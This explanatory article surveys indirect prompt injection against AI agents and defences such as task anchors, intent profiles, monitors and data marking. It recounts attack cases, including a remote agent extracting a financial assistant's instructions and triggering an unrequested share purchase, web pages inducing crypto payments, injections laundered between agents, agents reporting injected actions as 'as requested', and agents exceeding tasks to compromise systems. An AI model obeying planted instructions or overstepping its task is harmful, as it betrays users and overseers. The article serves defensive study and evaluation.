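# Keeping AI agent conversations grounded in trusted context and detecting off-topic or injected instructions

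## How instructions from outside reach an agent during a conversation

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. Its tools may search the web, open a mailbox, query a database or pass part of the job to another agent, and each returns text that someone other than the user may have written. If the agent follows an instruction in that text, it is no longer working only for its user. Security researchers call an instruction planted in such text an indirect prompt injection.

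One kind of defence, context grounding, checks throughout a session that messages and actions still serve the task for which the user opened it. It depends on monitors, which are any components that inspect text, the model's internals or the agent's actions and can raise an alarm. What a monitor can notice depends first on how outside text enters the conversation.

### The agent loop

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, explain the loop with a cooking assistant. The user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and wants the agent to order the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, offers the user a few options, receives a choice, fetches the ingredient list, compares it with the pantry inventory and orders whatever is missing. Each step consists of an action (a tool call, or a message to the user) and an observation, which is whatever comes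 back. The ordered record of these pairs is the trajectory. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, the next action is a sample from the model *f*:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

Here *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the trajectory so far and *M*ₜ is the agent's memory. The memory holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's stored preferences and summaries of earlier conversations. The action *a*ₜ changes something in the world, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and returns a new observation. The observation joins the trajectory, and the model chooses its next action.

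A language model takes in the user's request and the text of a stranger's recipe blog as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security non-profit OWASP considers this the root cause of prompt injection, because there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the same point. Programmers dealt with a similar problem in database software by passing the command and the data separately, but a language model has only one input. Developers do put markers between the parts of that input, but the markers are also tokens, and the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to.

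Observations also stay in the trajectory, so text that a tool returned at the third step is still there at the tenth. If the agent writes a summary of that text into memory, it may turn up in another session. Siu and colleagues conclude that a check at the start of a session cannot be enough, because one early violation corrupts the context for every later decision the agent makes.

### Direct and indirect injection

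In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's system prompt. In an indirect injection, the instruction sits in third-party content and the user is usually the victim. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an indirect injection may not need any input from the user.

It is tempting to define an injection as any instruction that appears in data, and several benchmarks do. Siu and colleagues object that this ignores who wrote the instruction and what the agent is supposed to be doing. An instruction to delete a certain file is housekeeping if the user wrote it into a to-do list and asked the agent to work through the list. The same words are sabotage if an outsider slipped them in. A detector that flags every instruction in data will block the housekeeping. Their own definition of an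 indirect injection has two conditions: the agent follows an instruction from a source without authority, and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. A recipe blog that tells its reader to salt the water meets the first condition and fails the second, and nobody wants an alarm there. (For a direct injection the test is whether an authorised user's prompt conflicts with an objective that higher-ranking instructions have set.)

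To apply the definition, a monitor would have to identify the source of each piece of text, the task, and which of many inputs led to the action. Siu and colleagues treat these steps as "oracle functions", an idealisation from cryptography, to specify what information a perfect defence would need. They don't claim that anyone can compute these functions, because the causes of an action lie inside a neural network and have to be inferred.

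### A request for market news

In autumn 2025 Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two demonstrations in which the outside text came from another agent. Both used the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other and delegate work. A2A sessions are stateful, meaning both agents retain earlier messages, so a single request can grow into a long exchange. In the demonstrations, a financial assistant that had access to its user's portfolio and could buy shares passed a request for news about the AI market to a malicious remote research agent.

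In the first demonstration, the user's request is in row 10 of the financial assistant's activity log and the answer is in row 28. The rows between them record an exchange the user never asked for, in which the assistant disclosed its system instructions, its tools and their specifications, and the user's conversation up to that point. In the second, the assistant received a proper news summary but also bought ten shares on the user's behalf before answering. Unit 42 could see all this because its developer interface displayed every internal step. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only a market briefing.

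According to Unit 42, the technique does not exploit a flaw in A2A. It can work on any protocol with memory if the agents trust each other by default, though the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents. The purchase also depended on the attacker knowing which tools the assistant had. Both cases were staged and have no success rate, so they show that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it would occur. Unit 42 recommended context grounding as one of the controls against the technique, but gave no measurement of how well it works.

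### What researchers have found since

Unit 42 had not observed this attack in the wild. Most attacks that researchers have documented since then are cruder and use instructions placed on web pages. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, lists pages with instructions meant to make agents send money, destroy data or leak it. It also describes a scam advertisement with a hidden instruction for automated ad reviewers to approve it. The team concluded that attackers now use indirect injection in real attacks, though it knew of no confirmed case in which such an instruction had worked on a deployed ad checker.

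Nearly all figures from the open web measure how often injections are present, rather than how often they succeed. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues made the most careful count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 tell-tale phrases, then sorted the matches partly by hand. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387. More than half of the matches in the archive were false positives, such as tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection. The count is a lower bound and is biased toward injections with tell-tale wording, because the search would miss an instruction phrased like the rest of the page.

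Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, each in four formats. The model obeyed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which does not show that a passage was invisible to human readers. The rate was much lower when models received the page's code, partly because some pages were too long for some models, and a model that returns no usable answer cannot obey an injection. In six runs the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, so an agent that warns of an injection may still follow it. The models had no tools, so the test measured only how they read a page, and a real agent might do better or worse.

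Google scanned the same archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found mainly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and site owners trying to keep AI systems away or steer their summaries. The few malicious attempts were unsophisticated, although their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint, which found attempts at payment fraud. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint thought the reuse of templates across sites suggested organised tooling.

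The best-documented attack from the summer also sought payment. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on 6 July that the security company Zscaler had found live sites built to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested one of these sites in a sandbox on an agent with browsing and payment tools, running the agent with 26 different models. Four of them paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The attacker's wallet had received money, but never the amount that the site asked for. The test shows that the attack can work on models people actually use, but the payments to the wallet are no evidence that it has worked outside the sandbox.

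Criminal interest seems to be growing. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026), the security company Bitsight found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67% on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. That figure combines all three subjects and measures discussion rather than attacks. OWASP's latest report draws on vendor advisories and breach reports, whereas the previous edition listed plausible threats. It links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk, but some of the incidents it collects did not involve prompt injection. The malicious MCP server that Help Net Security describes, which went through fifteen clean versions before it began to leak data, relied on ordinary malicious code in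 a tool and did not need to manipulate an agent.

A web crawl can find an instruction on a page but can't show what an agent did after reading it. A successful attack on a private session may also leave no public trace, so the absence of confirmed victims is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Drift, and two meanings of grounding

Drift is any departure by an agent from its task or purpose. An injection can cause it, as in the purchase of the ten shares, but an agent may also misread its task, lose track of it over a long session or pursue it by unauthorised means. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, a summary of OWASP's incident list for the third quarter of 2026, includes agents under evaluation that went beyond their assigned tasks and compromised outside systems, and it mentions no outside attacker. Searching incoming text for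 planted instructions would not reveal this kind of drift, but comparing the agent's actions with its task may still do so.

The word "grounding" has two meanings in this field, and writers do not always say which one they intend. Context grounding means keeping a conversation on its task. Groundedness is the degree to which the sources supplied to the model support the claims in its answer. An agent can achieve one without the other. For example, the financial assistant could write a market briefing that fully agrees with the research agent's sources, but also trade ten shares the user never ordered. It could also keep to its task of fetching and summarising news, but get a company's revenue wrong.

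Some attacks fall between the two. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains an instruction to recommend that hotel. The instruction corrupts only the recommendation. The agent stays on its task, takes no forbidden action, and may even give an answer that matches the listing.

### How researchers measure attacks and monitors

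Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times without an attack and ten times with an injection in one of the tool results. Without an attack, the agent completes the user's task eight times. In the attacked runs, it carries out the attacker's goal three times, completes only the user's task five times, and does neither twice. A monitor gives each of the twenty runs a suspicion score. At the tester's chosen threshold, it flags one of the runs without an attack. If each attacked run is paired with each run without an attack, the attacked run has the higher score in 92 of the 100 pairs.

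| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without attack | Share of harmless runs in which the agent completes the user's task | 80% |
| Utility under attack | Share of attacked runs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects | 50% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked runs in which it carries out the attacker's goal | 30% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless runs that the monitor flags | 10% |
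| AUROC | Probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless case (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.92 |

None of these figures means much alone. If the monitor stops every run it flags, and it catches two of the three hijacked runs in time, the attack success rate falls to 10%. If the harmless run it stopped was one of the eight good ones, utility without attack falls to 70%. A monitor that stopped everything would bring both to zero. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator cannot work out from it how many alarms to expect or how many will be genuine, which will be few because attacks are rare. A tester can also count an attack either when an injection is present or only when the agent obeys it, and scores based on these two definitions are not interchangeable.

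### AgentDojo

Many of the published results on injection come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024. It simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and file storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has working tools, and the agent's actions change stored data such as the contents of an inbox. The first version has 97 harmless user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace gives 629 test cases. By 2026 there were more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

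In a typical case, the user asks how many appointments she has today, and an item the agent reads while answering contains an instruction to send a security code to an outsider. For each user task, Debenedetti and colleagues listed the tool calls that a correct solution needs, so that they could place injections in data the agent would read. After the run, one program compares the state before and after to check, for example, whether the message was sent or money was moved. Another checks whether the agent completed the user's task. Other benchmarks have a second language model judge the outcome. The researchers decided against this because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

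In the 2024 scores, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, presumably because weaker models often failed to finish the attacker's task even after they began following the injected instructions. This still matters for reading newer scores, because a low attack success rate can reflect a model's lack of ability. Testers can partly check for this in AgentDojo by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and seeing whether it can carry it out. Averages also hide large differences between cases. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where attackers control much of what the tools return, and in none of the cases built on one of the attacker's goals in the travel agency tests.

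Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four of its workplaces. But the benchmark has two gaps as a test of context grounding. First, its original version gives the agent one task at a time and starts afresh after each, whereas the research agent in Unit 42's demonstrations worked through a long open session and could adapt to each reply. Second, many of its attacker goals have little to do with what the user wants, which makes them easier to tell apart from the task. In 17% of the original cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, so a monitor can't detect it from the agent's choice of tools and has to check how the agent uses them.

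## Defining the task and purpose an agent is held to

A monitor can detect a departure from a task only if it has a record of the task. After its demonstrations with the financial assistant, Unit 42 proposed that an agent record the intent of the user's request as a "task anchor" when it opens a session with a remote agent. The agent would then compare the meaning of every instruction from the remote agent with this anchor. If an instruction departs significantly from the anchor or introduces an unrelated topic, the agent should flag a possible hijacking and end the session.

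Unit 42 proposed the anchor in an article that also promotes its parent company's products for securing AI agents. It did not test the anchor, specify what it should contain, or say how large a deviation must be to count as significant. It recommended context grounding but considered human approval of sensitive actions, given through a channel that the model cannot influence, the most effective defence.

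The anchor's contents matter even in Unit 42's own demonstrations. If the anchor reads "get news about the AI market", an order to buy ten shares is plainly outside the task. The research agent's questions that drew out the assistant's instructions and the user's conversation are harder to judge, because they looked like requests for clarification and a research agent may have a good reason to ask which companies interest the user. To catch them, the anchor would also have to record what the assistant may disclose.

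### What a perfect check would need to know

The formal framework that Siu and colleagues published in March 2026 is an attempt to list everything that bears on whether an action is authorised. They call this the execution context:

*C*ₜ = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *G*)

The user's request *p*, the trajectory *Tr*ₜ₋₁ and the memory *M*ₜ are the same as in the agent loop. *E*ₜ is the state of outside systems, such as the contents of the shopping cart. *S*ₜ is the set of sources authenticated at that moment, which includes a logged-in user but not a recipe blog. *G* is a permission graph that records which sources may access or influence which others. Whether an action is secure depends on this context, and a secure action has to satisfy four properties.

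| Property | What must hold | How the cooking assistant could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The request is one the agent may pursue, and the run as a whole still serves it | Sent to buy ingredients, it also puts a skillet in the cart because the recipe recommends the brand |
| Action alignment | Each single action serves the request | Asked for recipe ideas, it switches on the microphone to listen for mentions of food |
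| Source authorization | The instructions behind an action come from authenticated sources | It pays with a card that the recipe page named |
| Data isolation | Information goes only where the permissions allow | It mentions one user's grocery budget to another user |

A monitor would need five oracle functions to verify these properties. One extracts the objective from the user's request, and two judge whether the trajectory and the latest action serve that objective. The other two identify which pieces of text acted as instructions for the action and where each piece came from. A second language model can estimate the objective and judge actions against it, though not always consistently. Current methods can only coarsely trace an action back to the text that caused it.

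The functions distinguish a file deletion the user wants from one an outsider has injected. Suppose a user asks her agent to tidy a folder and lists file 13 among those she no longer needs. Deleting it serves her objective, and she gave the instruction. In another session, she asks the same agent to summarise a shared document in which an outsider has written an instruction to delete file 13. The tool call is identical and the agent has the same permission to delete, but deletion does not serve a request for a summary, and the instruction came from someone without authority to give it.

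### Does a defence need all four properties?

A check of action alignment alone would tell the two deletions apart, because the deletion serves one request and not the other. Data isolation plays no part, since the agent sends no information to anyone who should not have it. Siu and colleagues themselves say that the two cases in their file example differ only in the objective and in who is authenticated. They therefore go too far, at least for this example, in claiming that a defence that leaves even one of the properties unverified is structurally incapable of telling such cases apart, however sophisticated it is.

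The source does become decisive if the requests are the same, as when a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list and an outsider has slipped the deletion into it. The deletion then fits the request as worded, and only its origin reveals the sabotage. One would expect the formal definition to catch this, but it doesn't. Let *T*, *A*, *S* and *D* stand for task alignment, action alignment, authenticated sources and data isolation. The definition then reduces to:

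secure ⇔ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ (*S* ∨ *A*) ∧ *D*

The term in brackets, the source check, passes if every instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source or if the action serves the user's objective (*A*). The formula already requires *A* separately, and the source check always passes when *A* holds, so a defence without the source check would reach the same decisions. This contradicts the researchers' statement that no smaller set of the properties is enough.

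The researchers added the alternative so that an agent could still follow a recipe's instruction about oven temperature, which a strict source check would forbid. But the alternative also lets their own payment card example pass the formula. Completing the purchase helps with the user's dinner, so the formula counts the action as aligned, yet the researchers call it a breach because only the user should decide which card to use.

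The two examples are compatible if authority attaches to single decisions rather than to whole actions. A recipe may set the oven temperature but not choose the payment card. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses a definition of injection under which planted content is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision its source has no authority to make, even if the agent never leaves its task. The paper suggests that future defences could accept each consequential argument of a tool call, such as the payee of a transfer, only from a source entitled to set it, but it did not test this.

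The paper's benchmark has 90 cases across three environments, and in each case an attacker tampers with a task in progress. Without a defence, attacks on the user's objective succeeded less often than attacks on the rules for a decision, on the options the agent believed it had, or on what it believed about the current state. A task anchor that records only an objective would therefore protect only the part that attackers in this benchmark found hardest to change.

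Data isolation is more clearly a separate requirement. In the grocery budget example, the agent may be doing a proper task for the second user, on that user's own instructions, and still leak the first user's information. The permission graph also settles a case that security engineers call the confused deputy. An employee asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent can read the personnel database but the employee is not allowed to. Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of source authorization, but the employee is an authenticated user and passes that test as they wrote it. The request fails because the employee does not have permission to access the database.

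They cite results from AgentDojo, where an injection detector cut attack success by 86% and a filter on the available tools cut it by 88%. Marking the data with delimiters or repeating the user's request cut it by at most 28%. They take these results as evidence for defences that compare behaviour with the task. The tool filter fits that description, but the injection detector scans incoming text, which they elsewhere class as an attempt at source authorization. The detector also reduced utility without an attack from 69% to 41.5%.

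Siu and colleagues derived the four properties from 87 papers on known attacks and do not claim to have proved them complete. One gap they acknowledge is that individually harmless steps can be dangerous together. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a repository and later make the repository public. Each action serves the task, but together they expose the file.

### Microsoft's intent profile

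In the framework of Siu and colleagues, the objective comes from the user's request. But the organisation that deploys an agent has its own purpose for it, which may differ from what a user asks for. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), Copty, Haiby and colleagues, all at Microsoft, propose that monitors consult an intent profile, a standing description of one agent's purpose and limits.

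The profile draws on three trusted sources. Organisational intent covers company policy, legal obligations and rules on acceptable use. Role intent describes the agent's job, including when it must pass a matter to someone else. Developer intent is whatever the agent's system prompt, tools, knowledge sources and expected workflows imply. If the sources conflict, organisational intent takes priority, followed by role intent and then developer intent. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it cannot permit what a higher one forbids. For example, if company policy forbids sending customer lists to suppliers, a developer's prompt cannot authorise the agent to send them.

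The user's request is not among the trusted sources. It may be legitimate, mistaken or hostile, so a monitor judges it against the profile. A language model extracts the profile once for each agent and sorts the contents into five parts:

- the agent's purpose, including the outcomes that count as success
- the tasks and workflows it may carry out
- the tools it may use, and under what conditions
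- the data it may draw on, and for what purposes
- the behaviour it must avoid, and the situations in which it must refuse, redirect or escalate

The profile has no authority of its own, because it only restates what the three sources require. If even one action breaks the profile's constraints, the whole run counts as what Copty and colleagues call intent drift. Reading a planted instruction does not count as drift if the agent ignores it.

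Monitors often have to decide before the agent acts, so Copty and colleagues also sort incoming requests into four classes. For an agent that books business travel, a request to move a flight to Tuesday is benign. A request for help with a chemistry assignment is out of scope, though the user probably means no harm. A programming request disguised as a travel question to get free help is abusive, because the user is deliberately repurposing the agent. A request to extract other travellers' passport numbers is malicious. A request that fits more than one class is treated as malicious if it contains an explicit attack, and otherwise as abusive if it deliberately repurposes the agent.

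The labels depend on the agent. Analysing a suspicious email for injected instructions is ordinary work for a security analyst's agent but off-topic for the travel agent. A detector that saw only the text of the request could not determine which agent had received it.

### Three tests of the profile

To test whether a profile helps classify requests, Copty and colleagues generated 1,000 samples and kept 887, spread over 35 invented agents. They set the correct label for each sample before GPT-5.4 wrote the conversation, so that the model did not label its own conversations. Another model, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, rejected samples that did not fit their labels. The researchers checked 100 of the remaining samples by hand and agreed with 98 of the labels.

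Copty and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the classifier in every condition and changed only the background information. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of a label's uses that are correct) with recall (the share of cases in that class that the classifier finds), and averaged F1 over the four classes to get macro-F1. Macro-F1 was 43% when the classifier saw only the conversation, 45% when it also saw the raw policies and configuration, and 79% when the profile replaced them. The researchers resampled the agents to test how much the result depended on particular ones, and the 95% interval for the 34-point gain from 45% to 79% was 29.5 to 39 points.

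The largest improvement was on out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8% with the raw material to 76% with the profile. Without the profile, the classifier had mostly labeled these requests benign. With the profile, it also found many more of the malicious requests, which it had tended to label abusive. The profile was made entirely from the raw material, so the gain came from putting the information into a usable form. Much of the classifier's task is apparently working out what an agent must not do, and the profile does this in advance.

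The test may have overstated the profile's benefit because MAI-Thinking-1 both screened the samples and extracted the profiles. Its interpretation of an agent's limits therefore affected which cases stayed in the test and what information the classifier received. To prevent any advantage from a shared style, the researchers did choose a classifier from a different developer than the model that wrote the samples. The test also used short synthetic policy summaries, whereas a real company's rules are scattered across many documents that may contradict each other.

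The test on AgentDojo avoids most of these problems, since its tasks come from other researchers and a program determines whether an attack succeeded. Copty and colleagues ran GPT-4o through the four workplaces with eleven injection techniques and obtained 10,536 usable trajectories. Of these, 2,480 contained a successful attack, 7,959 a failed attack, and only 97 no attack. The monitors had to identify the successful attacks after each run. All of them used GPT-4o and received the user's request and the full record of the run. One was AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that checks an agent's actions against the user's request.

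| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| With raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| With intent profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% |

The profile-based monitor had the best AUROC, but AlignmentCheck did much better on precision and F1, which depend on a threshold that the researchers fixed at 0.5. The figures imply that the profile-based monitor raised roughly 730 false alarms, against roughly 100 for AlignmentCheck, and caught only about 50 more attacks. Another threshold might remove much of this gap, because the monitors' scores are not on a common scale. Copty and colleagues report that the profile-based monitor was ahead at most false-positive rates, particularly low ones. An operator would need labelled runs to find the right threshold,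 and anyone who simply used 0.5 would be better off with AlignmentCheck. AlignmentCheck normally returns a yes or a no, though, and the researchers altered it to produce scores for its AUROC.

It is also unclear how much of the profile's lead comes from describing the agent's purpose. In this test the profile also included rules on how far to trust tool outputs and where a tool call's arguments may come from. Those rules target injection directly and might help a monitor even without a description of the agent's purpose. Because so few runs contained no attack, nearly all the false alarms must have occurred on failed attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work. The agents ran without any defence, so attackers could not adapt to the monitors, and the test covered only one agent model.

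In the third test, Copty and colleagues used a method they call input alignment, in which a model rewrites the user's request, the conversation history and the tool results to fit the profile before they reach the agent, and blocks them if no acceptable version exists. The right outcome was to complete a benign request and fully refuse any other. On the 887 samples, input alignment achieved this in 85% of cases, averaged over the four classes, compared with 78% for DataFilter, an existing tool that strips injected content from data, and 69% for an unprotected agent.

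The seven-point advantage over DataFilter comes mainly from out-of-scope requests, where the scores were 85% and 67% for DataFilter, with a smaller gain on abusive requests. Both methods scored 66% on malicious requests. DataFilter is designed to remove injections from data, not to refuse a user who asks a travel agent about chemistry, so the comparison includes a task it was not built for. The scoring may also have understated how well both methods handled malicious requests. In 81 of the 185 malicious samples, the attack was in untrusted context such as a tool result, and an agent that ignored it and finished the user's legitimate task may not have counted as refusing.

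Input alignment slightly reduced the share of benign requests the agent completed, from 97% without protection to 91%. Writing the profile into the system prompt instead gave an overall score of 83%, slightly above the 81% and 80% of two methods that change the format of the prompt. No agent used its tools in this test. GPT-5.6 Luna simulated the responses and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged them; its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 95 of 100 samples.

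Copty and colleagues argue that the profile would be practical to use because the compute-heavy extraction happens once per agent, and a smaller model might then handle each request. They have not yet measured how much accuracy a smaller model would lose. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the policies or the agent's configuration.

A profile cannot replace the anchor. Buying shares is part of the financial assistant's purpose, so its profile would permit the tool that bought the ten shares. The purchase was wrong because the user had asked only for news. A monitor would need the profile to judge whether the request suited the agent, but it would also need the anchor to check the purchase against that request.

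### When the request is vague

Many users do not state their task precisely enough to hold an agent to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has the agent and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy". This scope defines the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user will accept and when the agent must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks for flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport for a trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm them.

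An agreed scope is a much more usable standard for an agent's actions than a sentence about the user's intent. OpenAI recommends a partly structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, latest time, maximum cost and any further constraints, so that the platform can check and enforce it. Ordinary code can compare a price with a maximum cost, but deciding whether a message is "semantically aligned" with a request requires judgement. If the agent agrees on the scope before it reads any outside text, an attacker also has no opportunity to influence that scope. However, OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour and contains no measurements of how reliably models follow the procedure.

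OpenAI warns that if an agent asks users to confirm trivial actions, they may get into the habit of approving every request. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent should fill in missing details on its own while controlling its effects on the world. If it cannot tell what the user wants, it should choose the action that risks the least irreversible harm.

A vague request also makes it harder to recognise an attack. In an example from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), the user asks an assistant to handle the scheduling emails for a workshop and send confirmations "if ready". For such requests, the paper constructs pairs of nearly identical emails, a harmless one that invites a reply and a hostile one that falsely claims the assistant already has approval to act. Both are about the workshop, so checking the topic would not catch the hostile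 one. The assistant has to work out whether the permission comes from the user or only from the email, and "if ready" leaves unclear who decides when the confirmations are ready.

### When the user changes the subject

A user who has been asking about the AI market may then ask for a restaurant. This looks like drift from the original anchor, but the user is entitled to change the task. Unit 42's rule avoids the problem in principle because it applies to instructions from the remote agent. Any monitor that follows the rule must track who introduced the new topic, since the words alone don't show this.

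OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own fundamental rules come first, followed by system messages, developers and users, while tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so a user can override her own earlier request, but a web page can't override it. If it is unclear whether she has changed the subject or is asking a follow-up, the model should assume that the earlier context still matters where that is plausible, and consider the time between messages. For an anchor, this favours adding the new request to the old one over discarding the old one immediately.

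The developer's purpose limits what the user can have the agent do. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a recipe app's assistant for the latest sports news, and the assistant politely declines and offers help with cooking. Copty and colleagues would call the request out of scope. A user may therefore rewrite the anchor only within the profile, which the user may not change.

A user's message may contain text the user did not write. People paste in articles they have not read to the end, and an article may contain an instruction addressed to an AI system. If the definition of the agent's task automatically included everything in the user's turn, it would include that instruction too. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the pasted text begins and treat it as quoted. If an instruction in that text looks out of place and could do damage, the model should ask before acting on it.

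### When the user says "do what the email asks"

Some users deliberately ask an agent to follow instructions in outside text. A rule that an agent must never obey instructions in a tool result would make this impossible. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) tested a defence that marks tool results as data. A strict ban would also have forbidden a task the user had authorised, so its wording barred the agent from carrying out such instructions unless the user had explicitly asked for it.

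A user can give explicit permission without specifying how far it extends. If the objective is "do what the email asks", every instruction in the email serves the objective, and a literal check of action alignment passes them all. The user presumably had in mind something like moving a meeting and would object to an instruction to send her password. OpenAI discusses a user who asks an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, where an attacker has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant should point out that this is a strange request from an IT department and ask the user to confirm it before changing anything.

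OpenAI's general rule is that a model should ignore an instruction that arrives through a tool if it is unrelated to the task, and follow it if the user clearly intended it and it carries little risk. If the user might have intended the instruction but following it could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and tell the user plainly that it did. For instance, a programmer who asks for a new feature usually expects a coding agent to follow the project's own instruction files without asking.

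This leaves much to the model's judgement, which attackers try to influence. Giving each source authority over only specific decisions would narrow the problem. An email might be allowed to set a meeting's new time, for example, but not to determine who receives the user's calendar. In a similar example from OpenAI, a shop's assistant uses a customer's quoted preferences as a guide to style but ignores the part that demands free shipping. Somebody still has to specify in advance which decisions each source may control, and a user who says "do what the email asks" has usually not thought about it.

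### Who may amend an anchor

An agent's agreed scope must be able to change to stay useful in a long conversation, but it gives no protection if anyone can change it. OpenAI allows only the original user or the developer to approve a change, even if a step outside the scope seems to be in the user's interest. The scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the agent passes work to other agents, they must operate under the same scope.

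The anchor is safer where the agent can read it but not write to it. In some of the successful attacks in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, the agent carried out an instruction from a tool result and then told the user it had done so "as requested". If the agent could update its own anchor, it might record the attacker's instruction there as the user's wish, and a monitor that relied on the anchor would find nothing wrong. Memory carries the same risk across sessions. Siu and colleagues describe a hostile document that leads an agent to store a false note about a user's access rights, which the agent then treats as genuine in a later session.

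Injected instructions can also reach an agent when another agent delegates work to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines teams of agents protected by CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's plan from its trusted instruction before the agent handles untrusted data. In one case, a user asks the team to send two people feedback on their websites, and one of the sites contains an injection. The coordinating agent copies the injected text into the instruction it writes for the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treats that instruction as trusted, so it builds the attacker's request into its plan.

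The paper calls this boundary laundering and found it in every successful attack on teams whose agents each had separate CaMeL protection. An anchor built from the coordinating agent's message would have had the same defect, because that message was already corrupt when it arrived. The framework of Siu and colleagues does not cover this situation because it leaves open how authority passes between agents. When the researchers kept trusted instructions and untrusted data apart across the whole team, they saw no successful attacks, but the team failed some harmless tasks because its plans were fixed in advance and its agents could share less information.

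## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text

Even with a good record of its task, an agent reads the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Some developers change the model's input or training so that it gives untrusted text less authority. This leaves most tasks possible but guarantees nothing, because the model still decides which instructions to follow. Others put a program around the model to control what untrusted text can affect. This can provide guarantees, but it prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

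### Marking the text

The easiest method to adopt changes only the prompt. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, transforms untrusted text so that its origin stays visible to the model. The agent's software can put delimiters around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it, and the system prompt explains that text in this form is data. An attacker can type a fake closing delimiter but can't stop the software from marking every word. Encoding separates the text most clearly, but the model must decode it correctly to use it. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text.

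Marking untrusted text with delimiters or repeating the user's request doesn't reliably stop the model from obeying injected instructions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods depend on the model's instruction following, which is what an injection tries to steer. In AgentDojo's original tests on GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in about 58% of cases without a defence, 42% with delimiters and 28% when the user's request was repeated.

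### Giving data its own channel

Marks should work better if the model is trained to interpret them. StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts untrusted text into its own message type and fine-tunes the model to recognise the boundary. The developer supplies a list of messages with their roles, and a software library adds the reserved markers between them. A well-written library keeps all text inside its own message. An attacker can still imitate a marker or a finished answer, so the model has to recognise the imitation as data.

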